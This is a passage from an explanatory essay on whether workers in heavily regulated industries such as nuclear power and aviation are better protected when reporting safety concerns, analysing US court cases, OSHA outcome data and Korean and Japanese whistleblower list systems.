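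Other concerns involve aircraft that the FAA's rules may not cover. The employment law firm FordHarrison (2019) describes the case of Karl Seuring, a former Delta pilot who said the airline had fired him for raising safety concerns about its contract maintenance on a foreign military aircraft. A judge dismissed the claim after a four-day trial. FAA regulations mainly govern civil aviation, so someone who works on another country's military aircraft may struggle to identify a relevant violation, however dangerous the maintenance is. Seuring's case is only weak evidence of this, because a claim can fail for many reasons and one judge's decision does not bind others.

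No employee in the Board decisions above lost because a serious hazard fell outside every rule, as one would expect in an industry with high regulatory density. But employees with no rule to cite may also decide not to bring a claim, or fail to find a lawyer, so their cases would never reach the Board.

Curtis Ewbank's complaint about the 737 MAX may describe such a hazard. Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, had worked on the plane's flight-deck systems. In 2019, after the two crashes, he complained inside the company that managers had rejected a safeguard called synthetic airspeed because of its cost and the pilot training it might require. The system estimates a plane's speed from other data so that the plane's computers can detect false sensor readings. Boeing already used it on the 787. The Senate Commerce Committee included Ewbank's concerns in its 2021 report on aviation whistleblowers.

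The FAA had certified the MAX without synthetic airspeed, which suggests that no prescriptive rule required it. If Ewbank had said only that Boeing should have added a valuable safeguard, his complaint would have described a danger but not a violation. AIR21 would then have offered him little protection, even after the 2020 Act made clear that the statute covers Boeing's employees.

But a lawyer would probably also have cited the FAA's broader certification requirements, such as 14 C.F.R. § 25.1309, which requires manufacturers to make catastrophic system failures extremely improbable. Ewbank could have argued that the MAX did not meet this standard without better protection against faulty sensors. Boeing could have replied that the FAA had reviewed and approved the design. That approval would not have settled the matter, because the FAA can make mistakes or receive incomplete information,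 but it would have made it harder to show that a belief in a violation was reasonable.

Today, an engineer in his position could also report a violation of Part 5 if Boeing had never properly assessed the risk of false airspeed readings. But if Boeing had assessed the risk carefully and decided to accept it, the engineer would again have to rely on a broad design standard that the FAA believed the plane had met.

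## Why do so many quality complaints at nuclear plants count as protected?

Federal law requires nuclear plants to write procedures for their safety-related work and to follow them. A worker who reports that someone skipped a step is therefore usually also reporting a violation of federal rules, and the nuclear industry's whistleblower statute protects such reports. The statute also has a catch-all clause that could protect some complaints that don't involve a violation, although courts have read it fairly narrowly.

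### How a plant's procedures become federal rules

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, enforces 18 short quality criteria that date from 1970 and appear in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Appendix B to Part 50*. They apply to every activity that affects the safety functions of equipment meant to prevent accidents or limit their consequences, from design and purchasing to cleaning, inspection and repair.

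Criterion I requires that the people who check the work have enough authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems, recommend solutions and verify that someone has carried them out. They must also report to managers senior enough to keep them independent of cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. A company that pressures inspectors to pass bad work before a deadline may be violating Criterion I even if the work later turns out to be sound.

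Criterion V requires the company to describe all work affecting quality in written instructions, procedures or drawings, and to follow them. The documents must also include criteria for judging whether important work is satisfactory, such as a minimum thickness.

Criterion XVI requires the company to find and correct "conditions adverse to quality" promptly. These include malfunctions, defective materials and departures from specifications. If the condition is significant, the company must also find its cause, stop it from happening again and report it to management. Ignoring a known defect is therefore a violation separate from the defect.

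Like the FAA's Part 5, these are management-based rules. The company's own drawing, often following an industry code, specifies how thick a weld must be, and Criterion V requires the company to follow that drawing. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) makes carrying out the quality programme a condition of every reactor operating licence, so a plant that ignores its programme also breaches its licence.

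At a nuclear plant, a complaint that a company broke its own operating practices, like the one in *Turner*, could therefore describe a violation of federal law.

Criterion IV extends these duties to suppliers. Where necessary, purchase documents must require contractors and subcontractors to run their own quality programmes. A nuclear supplier in Ralee's position would often have agreed in its contract to run such a programme.

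### The whistleblower statute and the NRC's own ban

Congress passed the nuclear whistleblower statute, 42 U.S.C. § 5851, in 1978. It applies to companies that hold or seek an NRC licence, their contractors and subcontractors, and many contractors of the Department of Energy. Since 2005 it has also applied to the NRC and the department themselves. The current text in the U.S. Code's *Employee protection* forbids retaliation against an employee who:

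- tells the employer about an alleged violation of the Energy Reorganization Act or the Atomic Energy Act;
- refuses to do something those Acts forbid, after telling the employer why it is illegal;
- testifies before Congress or in a government proceeding about those Acts;
- starts, or is about to start, a proceeding to enforce them;
- takes part in such a proceeding or "in any other action to carry out the purposes" of the Acts.

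The catch-all clause in the last item could protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no rule, because nuclear safety is one of the purposes of the Acts.

The first item mentions violations of two Acts but not of NRC regulations, so an employer could argue that ignoring Criterion V violates neither Act. The NRC's own ban on retaliation, 10 C.F.R. § 50.7, removes this doubt for the licensees and contractors it covers, because it protects reports of "possible violations of requirements imposed under either of those statutes" (*Employee protection*, 2011). Courts have read § 5851 in a similar way, and the Sixth Circuit protected internal reports of regulatory violations in *Jones v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1991).

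An employee who wants back pay or reinstatement must complain to the Labor Department, not the NRC, within 180 days, twice the time AIR21 allows. The burden of proof is the same as under AIR21. Section 50.7 lets the NRC fine a company that retaliates, or suspend or revoke a plant's licence. It also forbids settlements that discourage an employee from taking safety information to the NRC.

Retaliation breaks NRC rules, so reporting it can be a protected disclosure. The Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* cites a 1991 decision that protected an employee who complained of retaliation for safety and quality work.

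### An example: the undersized weld

Suppose a welder attaches a support to a pipe in a reactor's emergency cooling system. The drawing calls for a weld 6 millimetres thick, but an inspector measures only 4.

| What happens | What federal law provides |
|---|---|
| The welder makes the weld too thin. | Criterion V requires the work to match the drawing. Criterion IX requires qualified welders to use qualified procedures. |
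| An inspector measures the weld. | Criterion X requires someone other than the welder to inspect the work. |
| The inspector tags the support and files a report. | Criterion XV requires the company to prevent accidental use of a part that does not conform, and to decide whether to accept, reject or repair it. |
| A supervisor removes the tag and tells the crew to carry on. | This bypasses the decision required by Criterion XV, and Criterion XVI requires prompt correction. |
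| The inspector complains to the plant manager, who fires him. | § 5851 and § 50.7 forbid the company to fire him for the complaint. |

The inspector's measurement and the drawing are enough to make his belief in a violation reasonable, and he does not have to show that the weld would ever fail.

An employer might argue that a bad weld caught by an inspector shows the quality programme is working. That argument would have some force if the crew had repaired the weld straight away, but it is much weaker once a supervisor has removed the tag, because the company is then ignoring its own system for dealing with defects.

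A welder in a furniture factory could make the same mistake and depart from the drawing without breaking any regulation. An inspector who complained about it would probably have no legal violation to report, unless some other law covered the product.

The protection could also change without an amendment to § 5851. In July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed letting licensees choose a different, "internationally aligned" quality framework. Inspectors would lose little protection if that framework still required plants to follow their own procedures, but if it made more of the procedures voluntary, fewer complaints would concern a violation.

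### Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems

Robert Mackowiak was a quality control inspector for University Nuclear Systems (UNSI), which was installing the heating, ventilation and air conditioning at a nuclear plant under construction in Richland, Washington. He had 18 years' experience as a welder and, unlike most of his fellow inspectors, a certificate from the American Welding Society. The Ninth Circuit's *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems, Inc* (1984) describes how he lost his job.

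When Mackowiak found faulty work, he had to put a red tag on it and file a report. The work could not resume until UNSI's engineers resolved the problem. If he only suspected a problem, he sent the quality assurance department a "request for information".

In September 1981, NRC inspectors were investigating UNSI's work. Mackowiak and his wife, who was also an inspector at UNSI, met them at home and made several allegations. UNSI's quality assurance manager later asked an NRC inspector whether Mackowiak was involved in the allegations, and the inspector said he was.

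On October 22, the NRC discussed the allegations with UNSI officials. The same day, UNSI gave written warnings to Mackowiak and his supervisor, Virginia Robbins, and moved both to the day shift. In Mackowiak's warning, UNSI called him a good inspector. But UNSI told him he had a negative and mistrustful attitude toward management, and that it would dismiss him if he did not learn to accept its directives. Robbins lost her supervisory role and resigned the next day.

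UNSI withdrew Mackowiak's warning on December 1. Nine days later, he filed Request for Information No. 433, in which he reported that UNSI staff might have falsified "rod control" documents. He added that management would appear to condone this if it continued. NRC investigators later found that UNSI was not complying with NRC rules on the same subject.

In January 1982, Mackowiak put a red tag on a tool store that its attendant had left for half an hour. He had no authority to do this, though inspectors had been arguing with management for some time about access to locked stores. Bechtel, which had hired UNSI, then told UNSI to lay off about 8 percent of its workforce. The union contract required UNSI to lay off the newest employees first if their abilities were about equal. UNSI decided that Mackowiak's attitude made him inferior to inspectors with less seniority and dismissed him on January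 19. His manager later wrote him a strong letter of recommendation.

At the time, § 5851 did not mention complaints to an employer. It protected people who took part in a proceeding under the nuclear statutes or in other action to carry out those statutes' purposes. The Secretary of Labor, who then made the department's final decisions in these cases, still concluded that § 5851 protected quality inspectors' internal complaints. The Ninth Circuit agreed. Congress had modelled § 5851 on a mine-safety law, which another court had already read to protect internal complaints.

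The Ninth Circuit thought the argument was even stronger for nuclear inspectors, because Appendix B made them part of the NRC's system of regulation. It wrote that, in a real sense, everything they do occurs "in an NRC proceeding", since their duty is to enforce NRC rules. Appendix B gave Mackowiak violations to report, and its Criterion I also led the court to read the whistleblower statute more broadly.

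UNSI objected that it would have to keep "abrasive, insolent, and arrogant" inspectors. The court answered that a company could still dismiss inspectors for other reasons, but not "because they do their jobs too well". Under AIR21, carrying out safety duties competently and aggressively is not necessarily protected. Nuclear inspectors are better protected in this respect, even though nuclear power and aviation both have extensive safety rules.

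The court did not order UNSI to reinstate Mackowiak. The Secretary had found that UNSI fired him partly because of his complaints, but would have fired him without them. For the second finding, the Secretary had relied on an administrative law judge who thought none of Mackowiak's conduct was protected, and so had never asked whether UNSI would have fired him for his unprotected conduct alone.

The Ninth Circuit sent the case back so that the Secretary of Labor could separate Mackowiak's protected conduct from his unprotected conduct. Request No. 433 seemed to be a legitimate part of his job, while tagging the tool store probably was not protected. UNSI had described both as signs of a bad attitude. If UNSI could not show that it would have dismissed him for the unprotected conduct alone, the Secretary had to rule for him. Today an employer would need to show this by clear and convincing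 evidence, a requirement that Congress added in 1992.

### Complaints inside the company

Later in 1984, the Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about internal complaints in *Brown & Root v. Donovan*. The dismissed employee was also a quality control inspector, at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, and had reported problems inside the company. The court held that § 5851 protected only employees who had contacted a government body. This rule would have protected Mackowiak's meeting with the NRC at his home, but not Request No. 433.

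Appendix B was the same in Texas and Washington, so inspectors in both states could identify a violation with equal ease, but only the Washington inspector could safely report it to his own manager. Dense regulation could not help the Texas inspector because his claim to protection failed at the last stage, where the law has to cover the person who receives the report. This is good evidence for part of the rival explanation, that the design of a whistleblower statute matters independently of the safety rules.

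Most other courts and the NRC sided with the Ninth Circuit. In 1986, the NRC told Duke Power that employees could report quality problems to their employer without contacting the agency (the NRC's *Employee Protection from Employers for Revealing Safety Violations*). The Secretary of Labor accepted the Fifth Circuit's rule for cases in that circuit.

Congress settled the matter in 1992 by amending the law to protect any covered employee who tells the employer about an alleged violation. A welder or an electrician therefore no longer has to rely on an argument about the special role of inspectors. The same amendment extended the time for filing a complaint from 30 days to 180.

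Some courts had already protected workers other than inspectors under the older law. In *Bechtel Construction v. Secretary of Labor* (1995), as summarised in the Eastern District of Washington's *Sanders v. Energy Northwest* (2014), a carpenter named Nichols argued with his foreman about how to handle radioactive tools. Nichols understood from his training that workers had to put the tools in two bags and take them to a checkpoint, where a technician would measure the contamination. The foreman told him that one bag was enough, and that he could take the tools to a warehouse if the technician was not at the checkpoint. The Eleventh Circuit protected Nichols because he had raised "particular, repeated concerns about safety procedures".

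### Complaints that cite no rule

Unlike Nichols, who knew the procedure he was defending, many workers know only that something looks unsafe. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board addressed their situation in *Williams v. Mason & Hanger* (2002). The complainants worked with nuclear weapons at a dismantling plant and raised most of their concerns during that work.

According to the Department of Labor, the Board held that a concern can be spoken or written, but must relate to a specific practice, condition, instruction or event. The worker must reasonably believe that compliance with nuclear safety standards "is in question". The worker doesn't have to cite a law or regulation, or prove that anyone violated one. The Board reasoned that a nuclear accident would be more likely if workers who warned of imminent danger had to do either to be protected.

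This resembles the ruling in *Green*, but the Board's test still refers to applicable standards. The test is more helpful to workers who do not know which rule applies than to workers whose concern falls under no rule, who may have to rely on the catch-all clause.

The standard also has to concern nuclear safety. In *Smith v. Esicorp* (1996), an employee complained about scaffolding at a nuclear plant. OSHA set specifications for the scaffolding, and the NRC had standards for how it would behave in an earthquake. The Secretary of Labor found that § 5851 protected the complaint because the complaint extended to the NRC standards. In *Carpenter v. Bishop Well Services* (2009), a worker told OSHA about missing handrails and high hose pressure on a service rig. The Board found no protection under § 5851 because he had not reported any nuclear hazard.

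### "Definitively and specifically"

Even a nuclear worker with a real injury can fail to make a protected complaint. Gregory Sprague began working for a contractor at a Michigan plant in March 1992, helping to keep objects from falling into the reactor cavity. About a week later, radiation protection staff waited too long to spray the walls to keep particles out of the air, and Sprague was contaminated. He complained to his supervisor about "the stupid RP's not knowing what they were doing". The next day, a radiation test that normally took two minutes took two hours and showed abnormally high levels. He argued with the staff during the test and asked for a copy of the results, but they gave him a different report with the same information. His supervisor decided to fire him that day.

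An administrative law judge and the Secretary of Labor both ruled for Sprague, but the Sixth Circuit reversed in *American Nuclear Resources, Inc. v. United States Department of Labor* (1998). It held that a complaint must "implicate safety definitively and specifically", and that § 5851 does not protect every passing question or suggestion that might relate to safety. Sprague had never alleged that the contractor was violating nuclear rules, ignoring safety procedures or taking unacceptable risks. The court also accepted that his supervisor had fired him for being difficult to work with, and noted that the radiation staff worked for a different company.

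The decision seems harsh, since Sprague was complaining about a mistake that had just exposed him to radiation. He would have had a much better claim if he had described the mistake to his supervisor as a breach of procedure rather than as incompetence, by saying that the staff had sprayed later than their procedure allowed (assuming it set a time). In *Williams*, the Board was later more generous to workers who do not put their complaints in legal terms, though they must still connect their complaints to a specific safety problem.

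The Sixth Circuit listed "assuming unacceptable risks" among the things Sprague did not allege, and taking such risks need not involve a violation. This suggests that a worker who clearly explained a serious danger might satisfy the test even without a rule to cite. The court did not have to decide that, because in its view Sprague had explained neither a serious danger nor a violation.

In *Hoffman v. NextEra Energy* (2013), the assistant operations manager of a nuclear plant said he had reported inadequate staffing and poor maintenance of safety equipment. A judge found some of his complaints protected, but Hoffman lost on eight others, including discussions about staffing in which he had not specifically connected the problem to nuclear safety. The Board found that these eight did not fit any of the more specific parts of § 5851, such as the one that covers telling an employer about a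 violation. They therefore depended on the catch-all clause, and the Board rejected them because they did not meet the "definitively and specifically" test.

Regulatory density can affect whether even a complaint about staffing is protected. NRC rules set a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift, so a manager who reports a shift below the minimum is reporting a violation. A manager who thinks a legal number of operators is too few has to explain why this endangers the reactor, and a general complaint about workload will not be enough.

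In a footnote to *Hoffman*, the Board acknowledged concerns about whether the catch-all clause requires such a strict test, but it left the question for another case because Hoffman would have lost either way.

### A dispute over a severity grade

The owner of Mackowiak's plant, by then called Energy Northwest, was the defendant in *Sanders v. Energy Northwest*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit case. David Sanders, a maintenance supervisor at its Columbia Generating Station, had worked for Energy Northwest for 19 years. Employees there filed a condition report when they thought someone might have broken a procedure, and managers graded it Alpha, Bravo, Charlie or Delta, with Alpha the most serious.

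Sanders's department had to deal with a Bravo report after the company failed to cancel a former worker's access badge within three days of his departure, as its policy required. About two weeks later, managers rated a similar lapse in the security department only a Charlie. Sanders objected at a review meeting that the two cases were alike, but the next day he agreed to "let it go as a Charlie".

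Energy Northwest fired Sanders in April 2011. It said he had wrongly approved travel and living expenses for a contract worker who lived locally and was the father of Sanders's grandchild. The worker had received $7,177.30. Sanders said the approval was an error and that the company really fired him for his safety complaints, including one about its badging procedure.

The trial court dismissed the claim without a trial, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal by two votes to one. According to the National Law Review's *9th Circuit Dismisses ERA Whistleblower Retaliation Claim*, the majority saw only a "single expression of a difference of opinion" about an existing report. It thought this too weakly connected to a "concrete, ongoing safety concern", especially because management already knew about the badge problem and was dealing with it.

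Judge Susan Graber dissented in *David Sanders v. Energy Northwest*. In her view, the statute protects "any other action" that serves its purposes, and asking for a faster or more complete solution to a known safety problem qualifies. Nothing in the text requires managers to have hidden or neglected the problem. Graber also quoted more of what Sanders had told the plant manager. He had said he would let the grade stand but added, "I'm not in agreement." She thought a jury should decide why the company fired him, partly because the security supervisor had allegedly told him, "That's twice and I owe you one."

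Graber's reading fits the words of the catch-all clause better. The majority may have worried that every argument at a review meeting could otherwise become a retaliation claim. But even if Sanders's objection was protected, he would have had to show that it contributed to his dismissal, and Energy Northwest could have won by proving it would have fired him over the expenses anyway.

The law firm Pillsbury (2016) advised employers that courts are less likely to protect an employee who merely disagrees with management's priorities if the company has recorded the problem and is fixing it. Criterion XVI requires plants to record and correct many of their problems. A plant that complies is safer, but an employee who thinks it is correcting a problem too slowly or taking it too lightly may find it harder to make a protected complaint. Aviation engineers have a similar difficulty under Part 5.

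An employee in this position may still be able to argue that the grade itself leads to a violation. Criterion XVI requires a company to find the cause of a *significant* problem and prevent it from recurring, so giving a serious defect a low grade can lead the company to do less than the rule requires. Suppose managers at the plant with the undersized weld repair it but grade it as minor, although the same welder has made dozens of other welds. An inspector who says only that the grade should be higher risks losing, as Sanders did. If he says that the low grade means nobody will do the check of the other welds that Criterion XVI requires, he is reporting a suspected violation and a specific danger to the cooling system.

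## What happens to safety complaints when no rule fits them?

An employee whose complaint fits no rule will usually lose under a legality-based law, even after persuading a jury that the complaint led to the dismissal. A California teacher and a New Jersey nurse each convinced a jury but lost on appeal because they had not connected their concerns to a law that governed the conduct. The teacher had no such law to cite, while the nurse probably had one but relied on other documents at trial.

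### A coach's advice about protein shakes

James Carter taught and coached basketball at a California high school. In 2000, one of his players told him about taking a "weight gainer". The football coach had said the student was too small for top-level college football and had suggested protein drinks containing creatine, a legal supplement. About a week after drinking one, the student developed kidney problems and went to hospital. Carter told the school's athletic director, who said he would not act unless the parents got involved.

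Carter moved to a school in another district, where he learned that the football coach's wife would be the interim principal. Two years later, the district declined to keep him on. He brought a public-policy claim, and the jury found that his report about the coach was a motivating reason for the decision and awarded him $1,185,258 in damages.

The California Court of Appeal reversed the whole award in *Carter v. Escondido Union High School District* (2007). Justice Irion wrote that the district's decision may have been "arbitrary, misguided and petty", but that no law barred coaches from recommending weight-gaining substances to students.

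The closest law Carter could find was section 49423 of the Education Code, which allows school staff to help a pupil take prescribed medicine if a doctor and a parent agree in writing. A state regulation defined "medication" to include nutritional supplements. The court answered that the section permits certain conduct but does not prohibit any. It also had little to do with a coach suggesting a drink that anyone could buy in a shop. The court added that if the law contained the policy Carter described, teachers could not suggest vitamins or calamine lotion either.

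Section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower statute, did not help Carter. Creatine was legal, so the court thought nobody could reasonably believe the coach had broken a law. It also pointed out that Carter had gone to the athletic director because a student was hurt, not because he suspected a violation. This second reason disadvantages safety whistleblowers, many of whom presumably also report because someone was hurt.

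Irion compared the case with *Patten v. Grant Joint Union High School District* (2005), in which a teacher reported, among other things, that a male colleague was peering into the girls' locker room. The court treated that report as an internal personnel matter. An employee can therefore lose if the report reads like a complaint about a colleague, even when the conduct sounds unlawful.

Two years after *Carter*, the same state's Court of Appeal ruled for Jennifer Scott, the preschool director. Both employees worked with children and brought public-policy claims, and neither relied on a whistleblower statute written for schools. Scott could cite a staffing regulation, while Carter could cite only a statute about prescribed medicine.

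The danger in Carter's case was much less certain than in the other case, so the comparison is imperfect. Neither side introduced evidence about creatine, and the trial therefore did not establish that the drink had harmed the student. Carter might also have lost under a danger-based law.

### A nurse who cited the wrong documents

New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act is broader than section 1102.5. It covers objections to conduct that an employee reasonably believes is "incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy" on health, safety or the environment. Since 1997, it has also protected health professionals who report "improper quality of patient care", which can include a breach of a professional code of ethics.

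James Hitesman supervised the evening shift at a nursing home with about 145 patients. In January 2008, he noted that five staff members were off sick with respiratory and stomach symptoms and many patients had similar ones. He emailed his managers, then contacted township, county and state health officials under a false name. When he thought they had not done enough, he gave a television station copies of the home's records, with some of the patients' details still visible.

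The home fired him, citing the disclosure to the media. The jury found that his reports to government were the decisive reason but awarded him no money. The New Jersey Supreme Court then ruled five to one that the judge should have dismissed the case before it reached the jury.

Justice Patterson (2014), in *James Hitesman v. Bridgeway, Inc*, agreed that an employee needs only a reasonable belief in a violation. But the employee must identify a standard that governs the employer and separates acceptable from unacceptable conduct. Hitesman had relied on three documents:

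- A national nursing association's code of ethics told nurses to report questionable practice, but it did not explain how a nursing home should control infections. Hitesman also conceded that it did not apply to his employer.
- The home's employee handbook promised that the home would obey the law. It set no standard for dealing with infectious disease.
- The home's statement of residents' rights covered matters such as choosing a doctor and avoiding social isolation, which had nothing to do with his complaint.

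New Jersey did have a suitable rule, which requires nursing homes to write and follow infection-control procedures consistent with guidance from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Like the quality rules for nuclear plants, this is a management-based rule. The trial judge had cited it before the trial, but Hitesman did not put it in evidence or mention it in his proposed jury instructions, so the majority refused to consider it.

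Justice Barry Albin dissented, pointing out that Hitesman had testified about the "standard precautions" of the CDC and the state health department, such as when to use gloves and masks. Albin thought this was enough, since the Act was never meant to make employees act as lawyers. In *Green*, by contrast, the Court of Appeal had looked for the aviation regulations itself. But Green's case had not yet gone to trial, which gave the judges more freedom to consider law that his lawyers had missed.

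*Hitesman* is therefore weaker evidence than *Carter* about what happens when rules are missing. It mainly shows that even dense regulation does not help an employee who fails to use it. Hitesman might have lost anyway, since he admitted that he did not know which tests the home had run or whether the illnesses had a common cause. He also described his dispute with the medical director as a difference of opinion.

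The ruling could matter more for employees who report hazards that no rule covers. The court said that a "clear mandate of public policy" on safety must provide a definite standard for judging the employer, so a report of danger alone may not be protected. Patterson quoted an earlier decision that called for "a high degree of public certitude" about which conduct is acceptable. In earlier successful cases, the standards included safety regulations for school metal shops and limits on benzene in gasoline. The benzene case also drew on a guideline from a Japanese industry group, so the standard need not be binding law in New Jersey. Employees will have more trouble when they report a new hazard for which experts have not agreed on a standard.

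### Many rules but no proven violation

Frank Bordell had the opposite problem. He worked in radiation safety as a health physicist for General Electric (GE) at the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory in New York. His preliminary calculations suggested that as many as seven employees might have received enough radiation to require a report under a Department of Energy order. He said GE prevented him from investigating further. He took his concerns to the department. GE suspended him three weeks later and fired him eight days after that.

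Bordell knew which rule might apply, but New York's whistleblower law then protected private employees only if the employer had actually broken a law, rule or regulation and the violation created a substantial and specific danger to the public. Bordell conceded that GE had committed no violation, so the state's highest court, the New York Court of Appeals, rejected his claim in *Bordell v. Gen. Elec. Co* (1996).

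A lower court had reluctantly ruled that a private employee's reasonable belief that the employer had broken the law was not enough for protection. In *Frank L. Bordell v. General Electric Company*, Justice Mercure (1995) wrote that protecting employees with such a belief would serve the law's purpose. But three earlier bills with that standard had failed, and in 1986 the legislature had adopted it for public employees but not for private ones.

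Bordell also argued that GE, by firing him, had broken a second Department of Energy order, which forbade contractors to punish employees for good-faith complaints. Mercure called this argument circular, because a report about the firing could not have caused it. Bordell worked under both a detailed safety rule and a federal ban on retaliation, but neither gave him a claim under New York's statute.

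Regulatory density still matters in a state that requires an actual violation. In the invented example from the first section, suppose that only 30 percent of reporters can prove a violation, instead of 80 percent having a reasonable belief in one. The dense industry would then have about 14 protected reports instead of 36, and the thin industry about 3 instead of 9. Most employees in both industries would be unprotected. The employer may also control the evidence that employees need to prove a violation.

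According to Pospis Law's *Court of Appeals Broadly Interprets New York's General Whistleblower Statute* (2014), New York's highest court held that year that employees using the state's general whistleblower law need not name the relevant rule when they complain or when they file the lawsuit. They still had to prove an actual violation. The legislature later amended the law to protect employees who act on a reasonable belief.

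### Countries that list the laws

South Korea's Public Interest Whistleblower Protection Act applies to conduct that harms health, safety, the environment, consumers, fair competition or similar public interests. According to Asia Economy, the conduct must also breach a law on an official list and be subject to a penalty or administrative sanction. The Republic of Korea's English text includes violations that are "likely to occur", so employees do not have to wait for a violation to happen.

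South Korea's Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission (ACRC) runs the system. The list contained 180 laws when the Act took effect in 2011, according to the ACRC's commentary on the Act, *「공익신고자 보호법」 조문별 해설서* (2023). By November 2025 it contained 497, according to the commission's slides in IAACA's *Whistleblower Protection Practice in the Republic of Korea* (2025).

The largest increase came in November 2020, when the list grew from 284 laws to 467. Moon's *'n번방' Public Reporting Enabled... 'Sexual Violence Against Minors Under 13' Included* reported that the additions included laws on sexual violence and child abuse. The Labour Standards Act and three education laws joined the list in April 2021, according to the ACRC's *공익신고자 보호법 주요 개정사항*. Before these changes, the Act did not cover people who reported even clear breaches of these laws, unless the conduct also breached a law already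 on the list.

Under a list system, only rules in the listed laws count towards regulatory density, and even a list of nearly 500 laws leaves gaps. Chambers and Partners' *Anti-Corruption 2025* (2025) notes that the Act does not apply to general bribery.

In 2021, the ACRC considered extending the Act to all illegal acts (Moon, *Public Interest Reports Expanded to 'All Illegal Acts'... Anti-Corruption Commission Seeks Opinions*). The change would have covered violations of unlisted laws, but employees would still have needed an illegal act to report. The commission's 2025 slides still used a list of covered laws.

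South Korea's AI Basic Act passed the National Assembly in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) described it as combining support for the industry with a framework for trust in "high-impact" and generative AI. The count of 497 laws was made before the AI Basic Act took effect and does not show whether that Act is on the list. If it is not listed, the whistleblower Act does not protect an employee who reports an AI company for breaching it, unless the conduct also breaches a listed law. Even if it is listed, the breach must be one that can lead to a penalty or sanction.

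Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act also uses a list. It covers a report only if the conduct breaches a listed law and the breach can lead to a criminal penalty or, since 2022, an administrative fine. Japan's AI promotion law of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with government policy but contains no penalties, so ignoring it would not be reportable even if the law were listed. Employees could still report a punishable breach of another listed law, such as the one on personal information, but the Act would not cover a report about a dangerous model if no such breach was involved.

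### Do special statutes explain the results better?

Green and Scott succeeded without a statute for their industries, while Hitesman lost despite one for health workers. We would expect the opposite if special statutes and regulators were what protect employees.

| Case | Rule that fits the complaint | Industry-specific whistleblower provision used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, aircraft parts | Yes, though it clearly bound only Boeing | None | Claim could proceed |
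| Scott, preschool staffing | Yes | None | Won compensation |
| Carter, supplement advice | No | None | Lost |
| Hitesman, infection control | Yes, but he did not rely on it at trial | Yes, for health professionals | Lost |
| Bordell, radiation exposure | Yes, but he conceded there was no violation | None | Lost |

The three Californian cases are the best evidence that rules matter in their own right, because they involved the same type of claim in the same state and the employee without a fitting rule lost. Hitesman had a special provision and several regulators to contact, and the county and state health departments both followed up on his reports. He still lost because the court decided that he had named no suitable standard.

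South Korea provides evidence for both explanations. Before 2011, Korean law did not protect people who reported illegal waste-water disposal, according to IOI's *The ACRC implements the “Act on the Protection of the Public Interest*. These people could cite a rule against the disposal but had no whistleblower statute to protect them, which supports the rival explanation.

Later changes to the list are evidence that rules matter. The ACRC already had a whistleblower system when the Labour Standards Act was added in 2021, but breaches of that law became reportable under the whistleblower Act only then. This example shows the effect of listing a law more directly than that of writing new safety rules, but both give employees another violation they can report. The ACRC can order an employer to cancel disciplinary action and ask the police to protect a whistleblower. In one case, it persuaded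 a court to reduce the fine of an employee who had helped hide an industrial accident before reporting it.

More people have also received protection as the list has grown. The Open Government Partnership reports an increase between 2011 and 2023, but whistleblower rewards and relief funds grew over the same period. Those payments and greater public awareness of the law may have encouraged people to report, so the increase cannot be attributed to the longer list alone.

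These few selected cases don't measure how closely regulatory density and protection are correlated. Judges may also have found failed aircraft parts more alarming than a protein shake, which could explain part of the difference between *Green* and *Carter*. Appeal decisions leave out employees who settled or never sued. A proper test would compare many retaliation claims from industries with different regulatory densities and account for differences in their whistleblower laws and the strength of the evidence.

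## Do whistleblowers in heavily regulated industries fare better?

Workers in heavily regulated industries can more often show that the law covers their complaint. The available figures do not show that they win more of their retaliation claims or that employers punish them less often.

Regulatory density directly affects only whether a complaint is covered, not whether the worker can prove why the employer acted. Retaliation itself depends on managers, who may break the law and accept the risk of liability. Density might affect retaliation indirectly. Managers may hesitate to punish a worker whose complaint they know is protected, but more rules also give workers more violations to report, which creates more occasions for conflict.

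### OSHA's results by industry

The table shows the results of OSHA's whistleblower investigations in fiscal year 2023, the latest year on its data page as of May 2026. It covers the statutes for aviation, nuclear power and railroads, and section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which protects workers in most private industries who complain about safety at work. The counts come from OSHA, and the percentages are shares of closed cases.

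| Field | Cases opened | Cases closed | Merit finding | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn | Moved to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 64 | 66 | 2 (3%) | 9 (14%) | 43 (65%) | 12 (18%) | 0 |
| Nuclear | 13 | 16 | 0 | 2 (13%) | 11 (69%) | 3 (19%) | 0 |
| Rail | 134 | 177 | 1 (1%) | 31 (18%) | 110 (62%) | 20 (11%) | 15 (8%) |
| General workplace safety | 2,309 | 2,688 | 12 (0.4%) | 675 (25%) | 1,550 (58%) | 451 (17%) | 0 |

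A merit finding means OSHA found reasonable cause to believe the employer had retaliated. The last column counts workers who took their claim to federal court under a "kick-out" right, which some statutes provide when the Labor Department has not decided a claim in time.

A single year has too few nuclear cases to show much, since one more settlement would have raised the settlement rate from 13 to 19 percent. From 2018 to 2023, 28 percent of nuclear cases (45 of 159) ended in a merit finding or a settlement, compared with 27 percent for general workplace safety, 19 percent for aviation and 14 percent for rail.

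The order changes if we leave out settlements, withdrawals and cases that moved to court. Of the cases it decided, OSHA found merit in 3.8 percent of the aviation cases (13 of 343), about 2 percent of the nuclear and rail cases, and 1.5 percent of the general cases. Aviation workers therefore did better than workers in general on this measure, although they did worse when the other outcomes were included.

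Neither measure compares a heavily regulated industry with a lightly regulated one. OSHA has detailed standards for many ordinary workplace hazards, so the workers in the last row often have rules to cite too. None of the four groups resembles engineers at an AI company subject to few safety rules.

### Why density cannot explain the differences

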